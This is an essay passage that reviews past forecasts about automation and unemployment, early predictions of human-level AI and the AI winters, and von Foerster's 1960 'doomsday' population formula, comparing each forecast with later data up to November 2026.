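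The commission's forecast was partly right. It projected 75.9 million non-farm employees in 1975, and there were about 77 million. But it had assumed 3 per cent unemployment, and a recession after the oil shock of 1973 raised the rate to 8.5 per cent. The commission disagreed with the Ad Hoc Committee less than the slogans suggest, because it too recommended a guaranteed minimum income, along with public jobs for people no one else would hire. Reuther and four colleagues signed the report but complained that it lacked urgency.

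### "Any work that a man can do"

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon is often quoted as predicting the end of human work. In 1957 he had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and in 1960 he wrote that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". The 1960 sentence comes from an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation of 1985. Muehlhauser quotes the surrounding passage, where Simon goes on to consider which of this work firms would pay to have machines do. He expected people to keep jobs in rough surroundings, such as driving earth-moving equipment, as well as some problem-solving and services that depended on meeting customers face to face.

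Muehlhauser thinks the context makes it unclear whether Simon was predicting anything like human-level AI, but another passage in the essay suggests that he was. In *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002), Langlois quotes Simon's forecast that in "much less than twenty-five years" machines would be technically able to replace people in every function in an organisation. That forecast was wrong by a wide margin, though the context does show that Simon was not predicting mass unemployment.

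His reason for expecting people to keep their jobs was comparative advantage, the principle that each worker or machine should do what it is relatively best at. Suppose a machine is better than a person at two tasks:

| | Letters in an hour | Repairs in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 10 |
| Person | 2 | 1 |

Suppose a firm has one machine and ten people, and needs ten repairs. If the machine spends an hour on the repairs while the people write letters, the firm gets ten repairs and 20 letters. If they swap tasks, it gets ten repairs and 100 letters. The machine is ten times as productive as a person at repairs but fifty times as productive at letters, so its time is better spent on letters. The firm gains by employing the people even though the machine is better than any of them at both tasks.

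Simon reasoned that if computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but only a hundred times faster than stenographers, firms would employ relatively fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. The number of stenographers also fell, as dictation machines and word processors spread. Langlois nevertheless judged in 2002 that the essay had held up remarkably well. Simon was right that engineers were much further from replacing eyes, hands and legs than from replacing the brain's handling of information, a point many later forecasters missed. People still drive most diggers, even though AI models can now write software.

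### When comparative advantage stops protecting wages

Simon restated the principle of comparative advantage in 1965. According to the summary of it in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Principle of Comparative Advantage*, people and machines can both be fully employed no matter how productive each is. This does not determine what the people would earn.

Comparative advantage protects wages only while machine time is scarce. If the firm in the example can hire a machine for $300 an hour, and the machine does ten repairs in that time, each repair costs $30. A person who does one repair an hour can then earn at most $30 an hour for that work. If manufacturers make so many machines that the price falls to $3 an hour, the person is still relatively better at repairs but can earn at most 30 cents an hour doing them.

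The software entrepreneur Martin Ford made this objection in *Comparative Advantage v. Machines* (2009). A brain surgeon who also cooks superbly should still hire a cook, because her time is limited. A machine that is good at both jobs doesn't have this limit, because its owner can buy a second one to cook. Ford concluded that firms would copy such machines until "all competitors are eliminated". His argument depends on copies staying cheap. A shortage of chips or electricity would keep machine time expensive, which could keep wages from falling while the shortage lasted.

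Employers won't hire someone whose work is worth less than it costs to employ them. They have to train and supervise workers, correct mistakes and obey minimum-wage laws, and workers have to earn enough to eat. Horses are the usual cautionary example. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million in 1960. Horses were still relatively good at some tasks, but for most owners their work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

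The principle also assumes that workers can move to the tasks where they are needed. Employment in American coal mining fell by 46 per cent between 1947 and 1954, and the National Commission found that hardship was worst where specialised workers lived in isolated places with no other employer. Other work may have made better use of a miner's time, but the miner might have had to leave home and learn another trade to get it.

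People would keep some jobs that machines could do, because customers want a person to do them. People who pay to watch a chess tournament want to see human players, although a chess program on a phone can beat any of them. Nobody knows how many such jobs there would be if machines could do everything else.

### Dated forecasts since the 1990s

In *The End of Work* (1995), the American writer Jeremy Rifkin argued that factories had once absorbed displaced farm workers, but that services would not absorb the factory workers displaced by computers. He wrote that more than 90 million of America's 124 million jobs were potentially open to automation, but gave no date for this. He also expected mass employment in private business to disappear from almost every industrial country in less than a century, a prediction that cannot be proved wrong until 2095. Over the next five years, the number of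 Americans in work rose by about 12 million.

Ford set a nearer date, forecasting in his 2009 book, *The Lights in the Tunnel*, that automation would cause significant and continuously rising unemployment within 10 to 20 years. He repeated the forecast in Angry Bear's *Structural Unemployment and Technology*. He was writing after the financial crisis, when unemployment was already high. Unemployment then fell for most of the next decade.

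Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford made the best-known estimate in *The Future of Employment* (2013). They labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not, with help from machine-learning researchers. They trained a program on these labels, using each occupation's need for dexterity, creativity and social skill, and applied it to 702 occupations. The program gave a probability of automation above 70 per cent to occupations that accounted for 47 per cent of American jobs. Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs were potentially automatable over "perhaps a decade or two" and declined to estimate how many employers would actually automate, but newspapers often reported the figure as a forecast that 47 per cent of jobs would vanish. The figure also depends on treating each occupation as a unit. In 2016 the economists Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn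 used the tasks that individual workers said they did and put the American figure at 9 per cent.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a much more testable forecast, though it did not include a probability. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years.

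The table compares each forecast with American figures. It includes the share of people aged 16 and over who were in work because the unemployment rate leaves out people who have given up looking, as the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution pointed out.

| Forecast | Period named | Unemployment when made | Unemployment later | In work when made | In work later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiener, 1949 | 1959–1969 | 5.9% | 3.5% (1969) | 55.4% | 58.0% |
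| Ad Hoc Committee, 1964 | "very near future" | 5.2% | 3.5% (1969) | 55.7% | 58.0% |
| Rifkin, 1995 | Before 2095 | 5.6% | 4.0% (November 2026) | 62.9% | 59.3% |
| Ford, 2009 | 2019–2029 | 9.3% | 4.0% (November 2026) | 59.3% | 59.3% |
| Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Perhaps 2023–2033 | 7.4% | 3.6% (2023) | 58.6% | 60.3% |
| Amodei, 2025 | May 2026–May 2030 | 4.2% | 4.0% (November 2026) | 59.7% | 59.3% |

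The share of people in work did fall, as Rifkin's row shows, but the population also aged. Among people aged 25 to 54, a larger share had jobs in 2024 than in 1995.

### The latest American figures

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, though economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). Unemployment still fell to 4.0 per cent. Rainey (2026) explains in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 that month and by a million over a year. Hourly wages rose 3 per cent over the year and prices rose 3.7 per cent, so the average hour of work bought slightly less than a year earlier.

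One month of job figures is weak evidence about AI's effect on employment. The payroll survey has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs, and Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) shows the estimate for September dropping from 60,000 new jobs to 3,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation. The month's losses were largest in leisure and hospitality, where few people do office work. Rainey adds that investment in AI helped manufacturing gain 13,000 jobs, so AI was also creating some work. The figures do show that the mass unemployment Amodei said could come had not happened by November 2026.

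Productivity, or output per hour, should jump if machines are replacing workers on a large scale. Since the end of 2019, American productivity outside farming has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year. The comparable rate from 1947 to 1965 was 2.5 per cent, which the National Commission did not consider a revolution. But official statistics could miss a change confined to a few occupations, and firms often take years to reorganise around a new technology.

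Labour's share of income looks more like what Wiener feared. Employees' pay and benefits fell from about 56 per cent of gross domestic income in 2000 to a little over half in 2025. (Gross domestic income is the total earned from producing the country's output.) But much of that decline came before ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Economists have also blamed foreign competition, weaker unions and the growing power of large firms, and labour's share alone doesn't show how much of the decline is due to AI rather than these causes.

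National totals are also a poor test of Amodei's claim about entry-level jobs, because young office workers are a small part of the workforce. In 2025 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found from American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen similarly. Employers may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors, such as over-hiring during the pandemic, and 13 per cent is far less than the half in Amodei's claim.

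## The claim that human-level AI is a generation away

The first researchers in artificial intelligence expected machines to match the human mind within a few decades, and several of them gave dates. The field took its name from a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. The organisers, who included John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, wanted machines to use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. *Symbols versus Cybernetics* quotes their expectation that a well-chosen group, working together for a summer, could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems. The workshop produced no such advance, and fifty years later McCarthy said the main reason was that AI was harder than they had thought.

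### Simon's four predictions

Herbert Simon made the best-known early predictions with dates in a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. He and his colleague Allen Newell published the speech as joint work in *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Simon said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He put no date on that claim, but he made four narrower predictions for the next ten years. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) reprints all four.

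| Prediction for November 1967 | When it came true |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | 1996 on a generous reading, by 2026 on a strict one |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Perhaps the 1990s |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about the characteristics of programs | Not yet |

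IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match almost thirty years after Simon's deadline. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a statement in algebra that had been open for about sixty years, though few mathematicians outside that speciality would have called it important. By 2026, AI models had solved famous problems that were unquestionably important.

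The music prediction is the hardest to assign a fulfilment date. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon heard one piece by Bach, one by a music professor and one by a program called EMI, and mistook the program's piece for the one by Bach. But these were ordinary listeners, and the program was imitating Bach's style. Psychologists borrowed ideas from computing, but they still state most of their theories in words or as statistical models.

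Some people doubted Simon's chess prediction from the start. Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* reprints the recollections of one man who laughed when he heard it, "because I knew too much about chess".

### Minsky's generation and McCarthy's decade

Minsky wrote in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961) that intelligent problem-solving machines would strongly influence the coming era and quite possibly dominate it. In another statement that year, quoted by Muehlhauser, he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". Minsky was 33 then, and no machine had done so when he died in 2016, but the forecast could not strictly fail because he had written "may".

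In 1967, Marvin Minsky wrote that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997, when machines still could not hold a sensible conversation or reliably name the objects in a photograph. His description fits 2026 much better, about sixty years after he wrote it.

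The evidence for McCarthy's forecast is weaker. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade. Moravec was a schoolboy in 1963, so he must have learned this from someone else.

These men may not have been typical. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early publications on AI gave no timescale, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

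### The *Life* magazine quotation

Minsky may never have made the most extreme forecast attributed to him. In November 1970, *Life* magazine printed "Meet Shaky, the first electronic person", an article by the journalist Brad Darrach about a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reported Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years", or between 1973 and 1978, there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average person. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. It would then educate itself, reach genius level in a few months, and a few months later have "incalculable" powers. Darrach added that other researchers thought this timetable wishful and commonly asked for 15 years, which would have meant 1985.

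According to Muehlhauser, Minsky vehemently denied the statement when he saw it in print and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he said that Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, who worked on the robot, complained that Darrach had described it hurrying from office to office, when his team had been changing computers throughout the visit and had never demonstrated anything.

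The article also contains easily checked errors. Darrach misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that Shakey could travel about the moon for months without instructions from Earth, collecting rocks and laying bridges over crevices. Daniel Crevier, who wrote a history of AI, says the robot could barely get down a straight corridor.

The article had embarrassed Minsky and Raphael, so their complaints are not neutral evidence, but its errors can be established without their testimony. Minsky's account of his own views is also uncertain. In the 1997 interview he said he had shared McCarthy's opinion that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky endorsing that range dates from 1981. It is fairest to judge Minsky by his published 1967 prediction, which was wrong but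 allowed far more than eight years.

The quotation is better remembered than the denial. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) cites Darrach's article as its example of the claim that AI is just around the corner. Other quotations from the period have changed as they were repeated. American Heritage's *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) dates Simon's 1960 sentence about work to the late 1960s and changes its deadline from 1980 to 1985. It also quotes Minsky, without a source, as adding that within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets".

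### Why they expected it so soon

Many early researchers thought that chess contained the essence of intelligence. Edward Feigenbaum, one of Simon's students, and the writer Pamela McCorduck recalled in 1983 that the young scientists expected to find general principles of thought in chess and apply them everywhere else. The scientists had overlooked that many brilliant chess players are unexceptional at other things, and that some brilliant people play chess badly.

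Early programs also did impressive things. The Logic Theorist, written by Newell, Simon and the programmer Clifford Shaw, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Arthur Samuel's draughts program beat a former champion of Connecticut. The General Problem Solver solved the puzzle of getting missionaries and cannibals across a river without letting the cannibals outnumber the missionaries. It did this by repeatedly looking for a step that would reduce the difference between its current position and its goal.

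The optimists argued from these results that intelligence is a continuum, that programs had reached its lower end, and that further work would move them up. In their 1963 anthology *Computers and Thought*, Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman asked whether there was any reason to suppose that machines would never reach human ability, and answered, "None whatever." But the absence of a known obstacle doesn't show that the same methods will reach human ability. Dreyfus replied that, by their standard, the first man to climb a tree could have claimed progress towards the moon. A 1982 article in *Fortune* called the mistake the "first-step fallacy".

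### Why small successes did not grow

The main obstacle in problems like chess was combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a program looks further ahead. Suppose every chess position offers 30 legal moves and a computer examines 1,000 lines of play a second. In the table, a move by either player counts as one move.

| Moves ahead | Lines of play | Time needed |
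|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 0.9 seconds |
| 4 | 810,000 | 13.5 minutes |
| 6 | 729 million | 8.4 days |
| 8 | 656 billion | 21 years |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 18,700 years |

By comparison, two players can fill the nine squares of noughts and crosses in at most 362,880 orders, and the same computer could try them all in about six minutes. Trying everything is useless for chess, even though a program that masters noughts and crosses this way can look like a first step towards it. Even a computer a million times as fast could look only about four moves further ahead in the same time, because 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 is already 810,000.

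The optimists knew this. Minsky wrote in 1961 that searching every path through draughts would involve about 10⁴⁰ choices of move, and through chess about 10¹²⁰. Even a computer made of all the particles in the galaxy could not finish the chess search in any reasonable time. He and Simon put their hopes in heuristics, rules of thumb for deciding which possibilities a program should ignore.

If a heuristic keeps only the five most promising of 30 moves at each step, looking ten moves ahead means examining about 9.8 million lines, which takes less than three hours instead of 18,700 years. But the heuristic has to keep the right move at every step, and one that does so 95 per cent of the time has only about a 60 per cent chance of doing so ten times in a row. Dreyfus complained in 1965 that every heuristic so far either discarded moves that might be good or failed to prevent the combinatorial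 explosion.

Programmers eventually overcame the problem in chess with a method called alpha-beta search, in which a program stops examining a move as soon as it finds a reply that makes the move worse than one it already has. The program still finds a move as good as a full search would, and at best it examines about 49 million lines instead of 590 trillion. Deep Blue, which used this method, could examine about 200 million positions a second. It could only play chess, so its victory also refuted the idea that a champion chess machine would have the core of human intellect.

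### Early doubts and the failure of translation

At a panel discussion in 1961, Shannon said that a computer did one small operation at a time and could fail because of a single wrong connection, while a brain seemed to do many things at once and to survive damage. He suggested that recognising patterns and translating languages might need a new type of computer, in which groups of components shared each job and no single component had an easily described function. Today's neural networks work much like this, although they run on digital chips. In 1963 Shannon wrote that machines taking over was a problem "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

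John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, was more sceptical. When Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" He died in 2002. By then, post offices had machines that read handwritten addresses, though these were far more powerful than a 704.

Pierce later chaired the committee that ended most American research on machine translation. Dreyfus reports that five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on this research in ten years. Early programs looked up words in a stored dictionary. They were easy to build and gave rough but sometimes usable translations. The remaining problems were much harder. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the example "The box was in the pen", from a story about a child looking for a toy box. To translate "pen" correctly, a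 translator has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not a writing pen, and no dictionary or grammar contains all such facts.

Pierce's committee found in 1966 that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text, and correctly predicted that "none is in immediate prospect". When the METEO system succeeded in 1977, it translated only weather bulletins, which are predictable and use a small vocabulary.

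### Dreyfus and his critics

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had a brother at the RAND Corporation, the research organisation where Newell and Simon had begun working together. Through his brother, RAND recruited Dreyfus as a consultant to evaluate its AI research (Brey, 2001). Dreyfus found that projects tended to begin with a striking success, followed by bold claims and then unexpected difficulty. In October 1960, for example, a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program of Newell, Shaw and Simon in 35 moves. W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and cyberneticist, had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years. Dreyfus pointed out that the theorem was elementary, concerning triangles with two equal sides, and that Pappus had given the same proof in about AD 300.

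Dreyfus also tried to explain the pattern. He quoted a chess player who began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended". The arrangement of the whole board had drawn the player's attention to that piece without his checking every piece in turn, and he started working through possible moves only afterward. Programs could work through moves but couldn't notice a piece in this way. Dreyfus argued that people also tell what is essential in a problem from what is not, and cope with ambiguity by making a meaning only as precise as the situation requires.

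He then went too far, concluding that the boundary of what computers could do "is near" and that flexible everyday intelligence would need machines that were not digital. Muehlhauser suggests that when Dreyfus wrote "digital computer" he often meant one programmed with the methods of the day. That reading makes much of the paper correct, but not its claims about translating natural language and recognising distorted patterns. Dreyfus classed these tasks, which digital computers now perform, as ones for which no program was possible, and stated that machines capable of such tasks "could not be digital computers".

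In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Seymour Papert, Minsky's colleague at MIT, pointed out that Dreyfus wrongly inferred from one method's failure that no method could succeed. Dreyfus also never asked what a computer a thousand or a million times as large might do. Papert took particular pleasure in reporting that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while his paper was in press. He insisted that there was "no stagnation" in AI, only the slower technical work of a maturing field. Papert was right that larger machines and new methods would matter, but Dreyfus predicted the next two decades much more accurately.

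Armstrong and colleagues point out that it would have been hard to know whom to trust. The Dartmouth organisers were the leading experts and seemed the most reliable guides, while Dreyfus was an outsider with no background in computing. *AI prediction case study 2* concludes that the computer scientists of 1965 should at least have allowed that some of his analysis might be correct, and watched whether the cycle of success and disappointment continued.

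### Lighthill and the disputed first winter

In 1973 Britain's Science Research Council published a report on AI by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician. He supported practical work on automation and the use of computers to study the brain, but opposed ambitious projects, such as general-purpose robots, that aimed to combine the two into a science of machine intelligence. He thought these projects had produced little of what their researchers had promised, largely because of combinatorial explosion.

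The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied in the same publication that the middle ground was basic research with aims of its own. McCarthy likewise argued that Lighthill had left out the subject of AI itself, which was how to solve problems, whether the solver was a machine or a brain. Researchers had not overcome combinatorial explosion, but Lighthill could not fairly say they had failed to notice it, since Minsky had published figures for it twelve years earlier.

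The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the Lighthill report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh. That motive is a reason to read Lighthill's criticisms warily, but it doesn't make them wrong.

Haigh argues that the first "AI winter" never happened. Many histories blame Lighthill's report for this period of falling funding and confidence, which they usually date from 1974 to 1980. But membership of the main American society's special interest group on AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books. The cuts in America had a separate cause. In 1973 Congress, worried about military influence on universities, barred the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, from paying for work without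 a direct military purpose. That hurt a few famous laboratories, and Haigh thinks their members shaped the field's memory of the decade.

His figures show that the AI community did not shrink. They are weaker evidence about funding, because anyone interested could join the group, and about whether members still expected human-level AI soon. The usual account is better supported on expectations. Muehlhauser's sources agree that most researchers had begun to realise how hard the problem was by the early to mid-1970s, and in a 1972 survey 42 per cent of the experts put human-level machines more than fifty years away. Researchers in the 1970s seem to have lost faith in the early dates, but the field does not seem to have collapsed.

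### The retreat to expert systems

McCarthy's own forecasts became much vaguer. In 1977 he said that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins coming first. He thought it would take "five to 500 years". The range reflected how little anyone knew, but it also meant that nobody could prove the forecast too optimistic until 2477.

Researchers meanwhile turned to smaller problems. In the early 1970s, Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU answered questions in fluent English about toy blocks on a simulated table. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that Winograd later admitted that he had carefully scripted the famous dialogue and that the program was never reliable, even with blocks. Many researchers concluded that general reasoning was of little use without extensive knowledge of the world.

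Feigenbaum's answer was the expert system, a program containing the rules a specialist uses in one narrow field. An engineer interviewed the specialist, wrote down rules of the form "if this is so, conclude that", and ran them on test cases. When the program made a mistake, the engineer traced the rules that led to it and asked the specialist what to change. Keeping to one field kept the number of possibilities manageable. The best-known commercial example, XCON, started with 480 rules for turning customers' orders into working computer systems. Its owner, the Digital Equipment Corporation, said XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year.

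In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers that people could talk to in ordinary language. Feigenbaum warned Americans that Japan might overtake them in computing as it had in televisions and motorcycles. The Pentagon's research agency, by then called DARPA, began a large programme in 1983 that included a self-driving military vehicle, and Britain resumed its funding of AI research. Muehlhauser thinks this second wave of excitement was mainly about useful products, not human-level AI. The Japanese project had built working parallel computers when it ended in 1992, but none could hold an ordinary conversation.

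Some senior researchers had expected trouble. At the American AI association's meeting in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale introduced a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" by describing a worst case for the next five years. The military vehicles and the Fifth Generation project would fail, every start-up would go bankrupt, and researchers would rename their projects to get money. He said some colleagues called this the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow an atomic war.

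McDermott called the scenario unlikely, but much of it happened. DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987. Companies that had bought expert systems to save on experts found that they needed new experts to maintain the systems, and by 1989 Digital had 59 technical staff maintaining its own. Many researchers did start calling their work "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". Haigh accepts this as a real winter, which lasted about two decades in the United States and Britain, although research and funding grew in South Korea in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

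In the late 1990s, about thirty years after promising human-level AI within a generation, Minsky told an interviewer that the field had not come very far towards a truly intelligent machine. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Scientist, quotes him as saying that it had "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

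## The claim that growth is heading for infinity

The first AI researchers based their predicted dates on what their programs could do, but an older group of forecasters extrapolated from past growth. They measured how fast something had grown, fitted a formula to the data, and calculated the date at which the formula would reach infinity. Only this kind of forecast contains a singularity in the mathematical sense.

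The historian Henry Adams was one of the first people to claim that growth was heading for infinity. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how he proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, measuring technical progress by how fast coal output doubled. He later extended the law to human thought, and in 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

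Coal output that doubled at regular intervals would never reach infinity, so Adams took his dates from a different rule. He said that a mechanical age had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, and that the length of each new age in years would be the square root of the length of the one before. That gave an electrical age of about 17 years and another age of about 4, which would bring thought to its limit in 1921. If the mechanical age lasted until 2000, the same steps led to about 2025. But these dates depend on the unit of time. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60, so if Adams had counted in months, his electrical age would have lasted five years. He also never explained how anyone would recognise the limit of thought, so nobody can say what should have happened in 1921 or 2025.

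The word "singularity" came from the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the designers of the early computers, who died in 1957. In a tribute published in 1958, his friend Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". After that point, human life could no longer go on in its familiar form. The wording is Ulam's, from memory, and mentions neither a date nor thinking machines. It is closer to Vinge's idea of a horizon than to a calculation that growth will become infinite.

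### How growth can reach infinity by a definite date

Suppose a quantity N starts at 1 and grows exponentially at 1 per cent a year, so that dN/dt = aN with a = 0.01. It doubles every 69 years.

Now suppose that growth is proportional to the square of size, so that dN/dt = aN². The percentage rate is then aN, which doubles whenever N doubles. This equation is easiest to solve by following 1/N. Dividing both sides by N² shows that 1/N falls by the same amount, a, every year. It starts at 1 and falls by 0.01 a year, so after 100 years it reaches zero and N is infinite.

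| Size of N | Years needed if growth is proportional to N | Years needed if growth is proportional to N² |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69 | 50 |
| 4 | 139 | 75 |
| 8 | 208 | 87.5 |
| 1,024 | 693 | 99.9 |
| Infinite | Never | 100 |

The same method works for any power r above 1, because 1/N^(r−1) falls in a straight line to zero. If r is just slightly above 1, N still reaches infinity at a finite date, but later.

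### The population formula of 1960

The physicist Heinz von Foerster of the University of Illinois applied this mathematics to human population growth. He was a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. With two of his students, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, he published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in the journal *Science* on 4 November 1960.

Biologists usually assumed that populations follow an S-curve, because crowding makes their members compete for food and so slows growth. Von Foerster and his students argued that people differ from other animals because they can communicate, which lets them form larger and larger coalitions until humanity is like a single player in a game against nature. More people might therefore mean better living conditions and faster growth. In *News just in*, Hart (2026) contrasts people with bacteria, which in ideal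 conditions can only keep doubling every few hours because they cannot think of ways to improve their situation.

The three authors collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that fitted them best:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The power of 0.99 means that growth was proportional to N^2.01, which is almost exactly the square. *Binary Population Growth Processes* (Fowler, 1983) also made growth depend on the square of population.

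On this curve, the population's doubling time is always about half the time left before the final date. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

The decimal .87 is the fraction of 2026 that had passed by 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that the exact day was a joke. Von Foerster's paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way, from May 2021 to May 2032.

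### What happened to the population

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |

For more than thirty years the real population was larger than the formula predicted. Systems scientist Stuart Umpleby's bibliography, *Papers on World Population*, lists a 1975 article called "Is Doomsday on Target?" and his own 1987 article, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population began to fall behind the formula's predictions in about 1993, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026).

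These totals make the formula look more accurate than it was. The world's population growth rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula's rate kept rising and overtook it in about 1975. The population stayed ahead of the formula's total for nearly twenty more years only because it had grown faster than the formula in the 1960s. So the acceleration described in the paper had stopped within a decade or so of its publication, and anyone who compared growth rates instead of totals could have seen this well before 1993.

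The formula would have failed even if nobody had chosen to have a smaller family. It required the population to grow by 3.7 per cent a year in 2000 and 14 per cent in 2020, and few countries' populations have ever grown by 4 per cent a year through births alone.

The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026, the figure in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026). The formula's margin of error can't account for so low a number. If the formula's final date were May 2032 and its other numbers stayed the same, it would still give about 33 billion people for November 2026.

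Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That is a little unfair, because the paper ended by calling for a "peoplo-stat", a way of holding the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature. The authors calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level, or slightly more than two children per family. Mapping Ignorance reports that the rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960. The authors thought such control would be extraordinarily difficult to establish, and their suggestions included taxing larger families heavily. China did limit births, but in most countries parents had fewer children without any such system.

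### Whether the authors meant it

According to the paper's subtitle, population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". That condition makes the claim what Armstrong and Sotala call a scenario, and the condition turned out to be false. But the text also includes the statement "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", which sounds like a forecast.

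In 1960, Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported that von Foerster "does not really believe" that people would multiply to infinity, and that he was using the equation to draw attention to accelerating growth. Luis Rocha, a scientist who discussed the paper with him, agrees, calling it tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). He says von Foerster wanted to show that a fixed formula cannot predict a system that adapts, and that people should curb their numbers before the planet's limits did.

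Von Foerster made this hard to see at the time. The historian Alan MacEachern, who has read von Foerster's papers, reports in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) that he never broke character in public. Von Foerster, who had trained as a magician, defended the article with spirit against critical letters. He wrote a withering reply to one letter, then had to revise it in a hurry when *Science* told him the letter was a joke. The archive also shows that he and his co-authors first planned to say that humanity would "choke" to death, then settled on "squeezed". MacEachern does not think the letters settle what von Foerster intended.

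The infinity was probably a joke and the concern about population serious. The paper should not be counted as a sincere prediction that the world would end. It did say "with considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace with population for at least three more generations, and that prediction has held up so far.

### From population to computers

The 1960 paper did not say exactly how a larger population improves its living conditions. Michael Kremer gave a more definite explanation in 1993. In his model, each person has some chance of having a useful idea that everyone can use, so a larger population produces more ideas, and these make it possible to feed more people.

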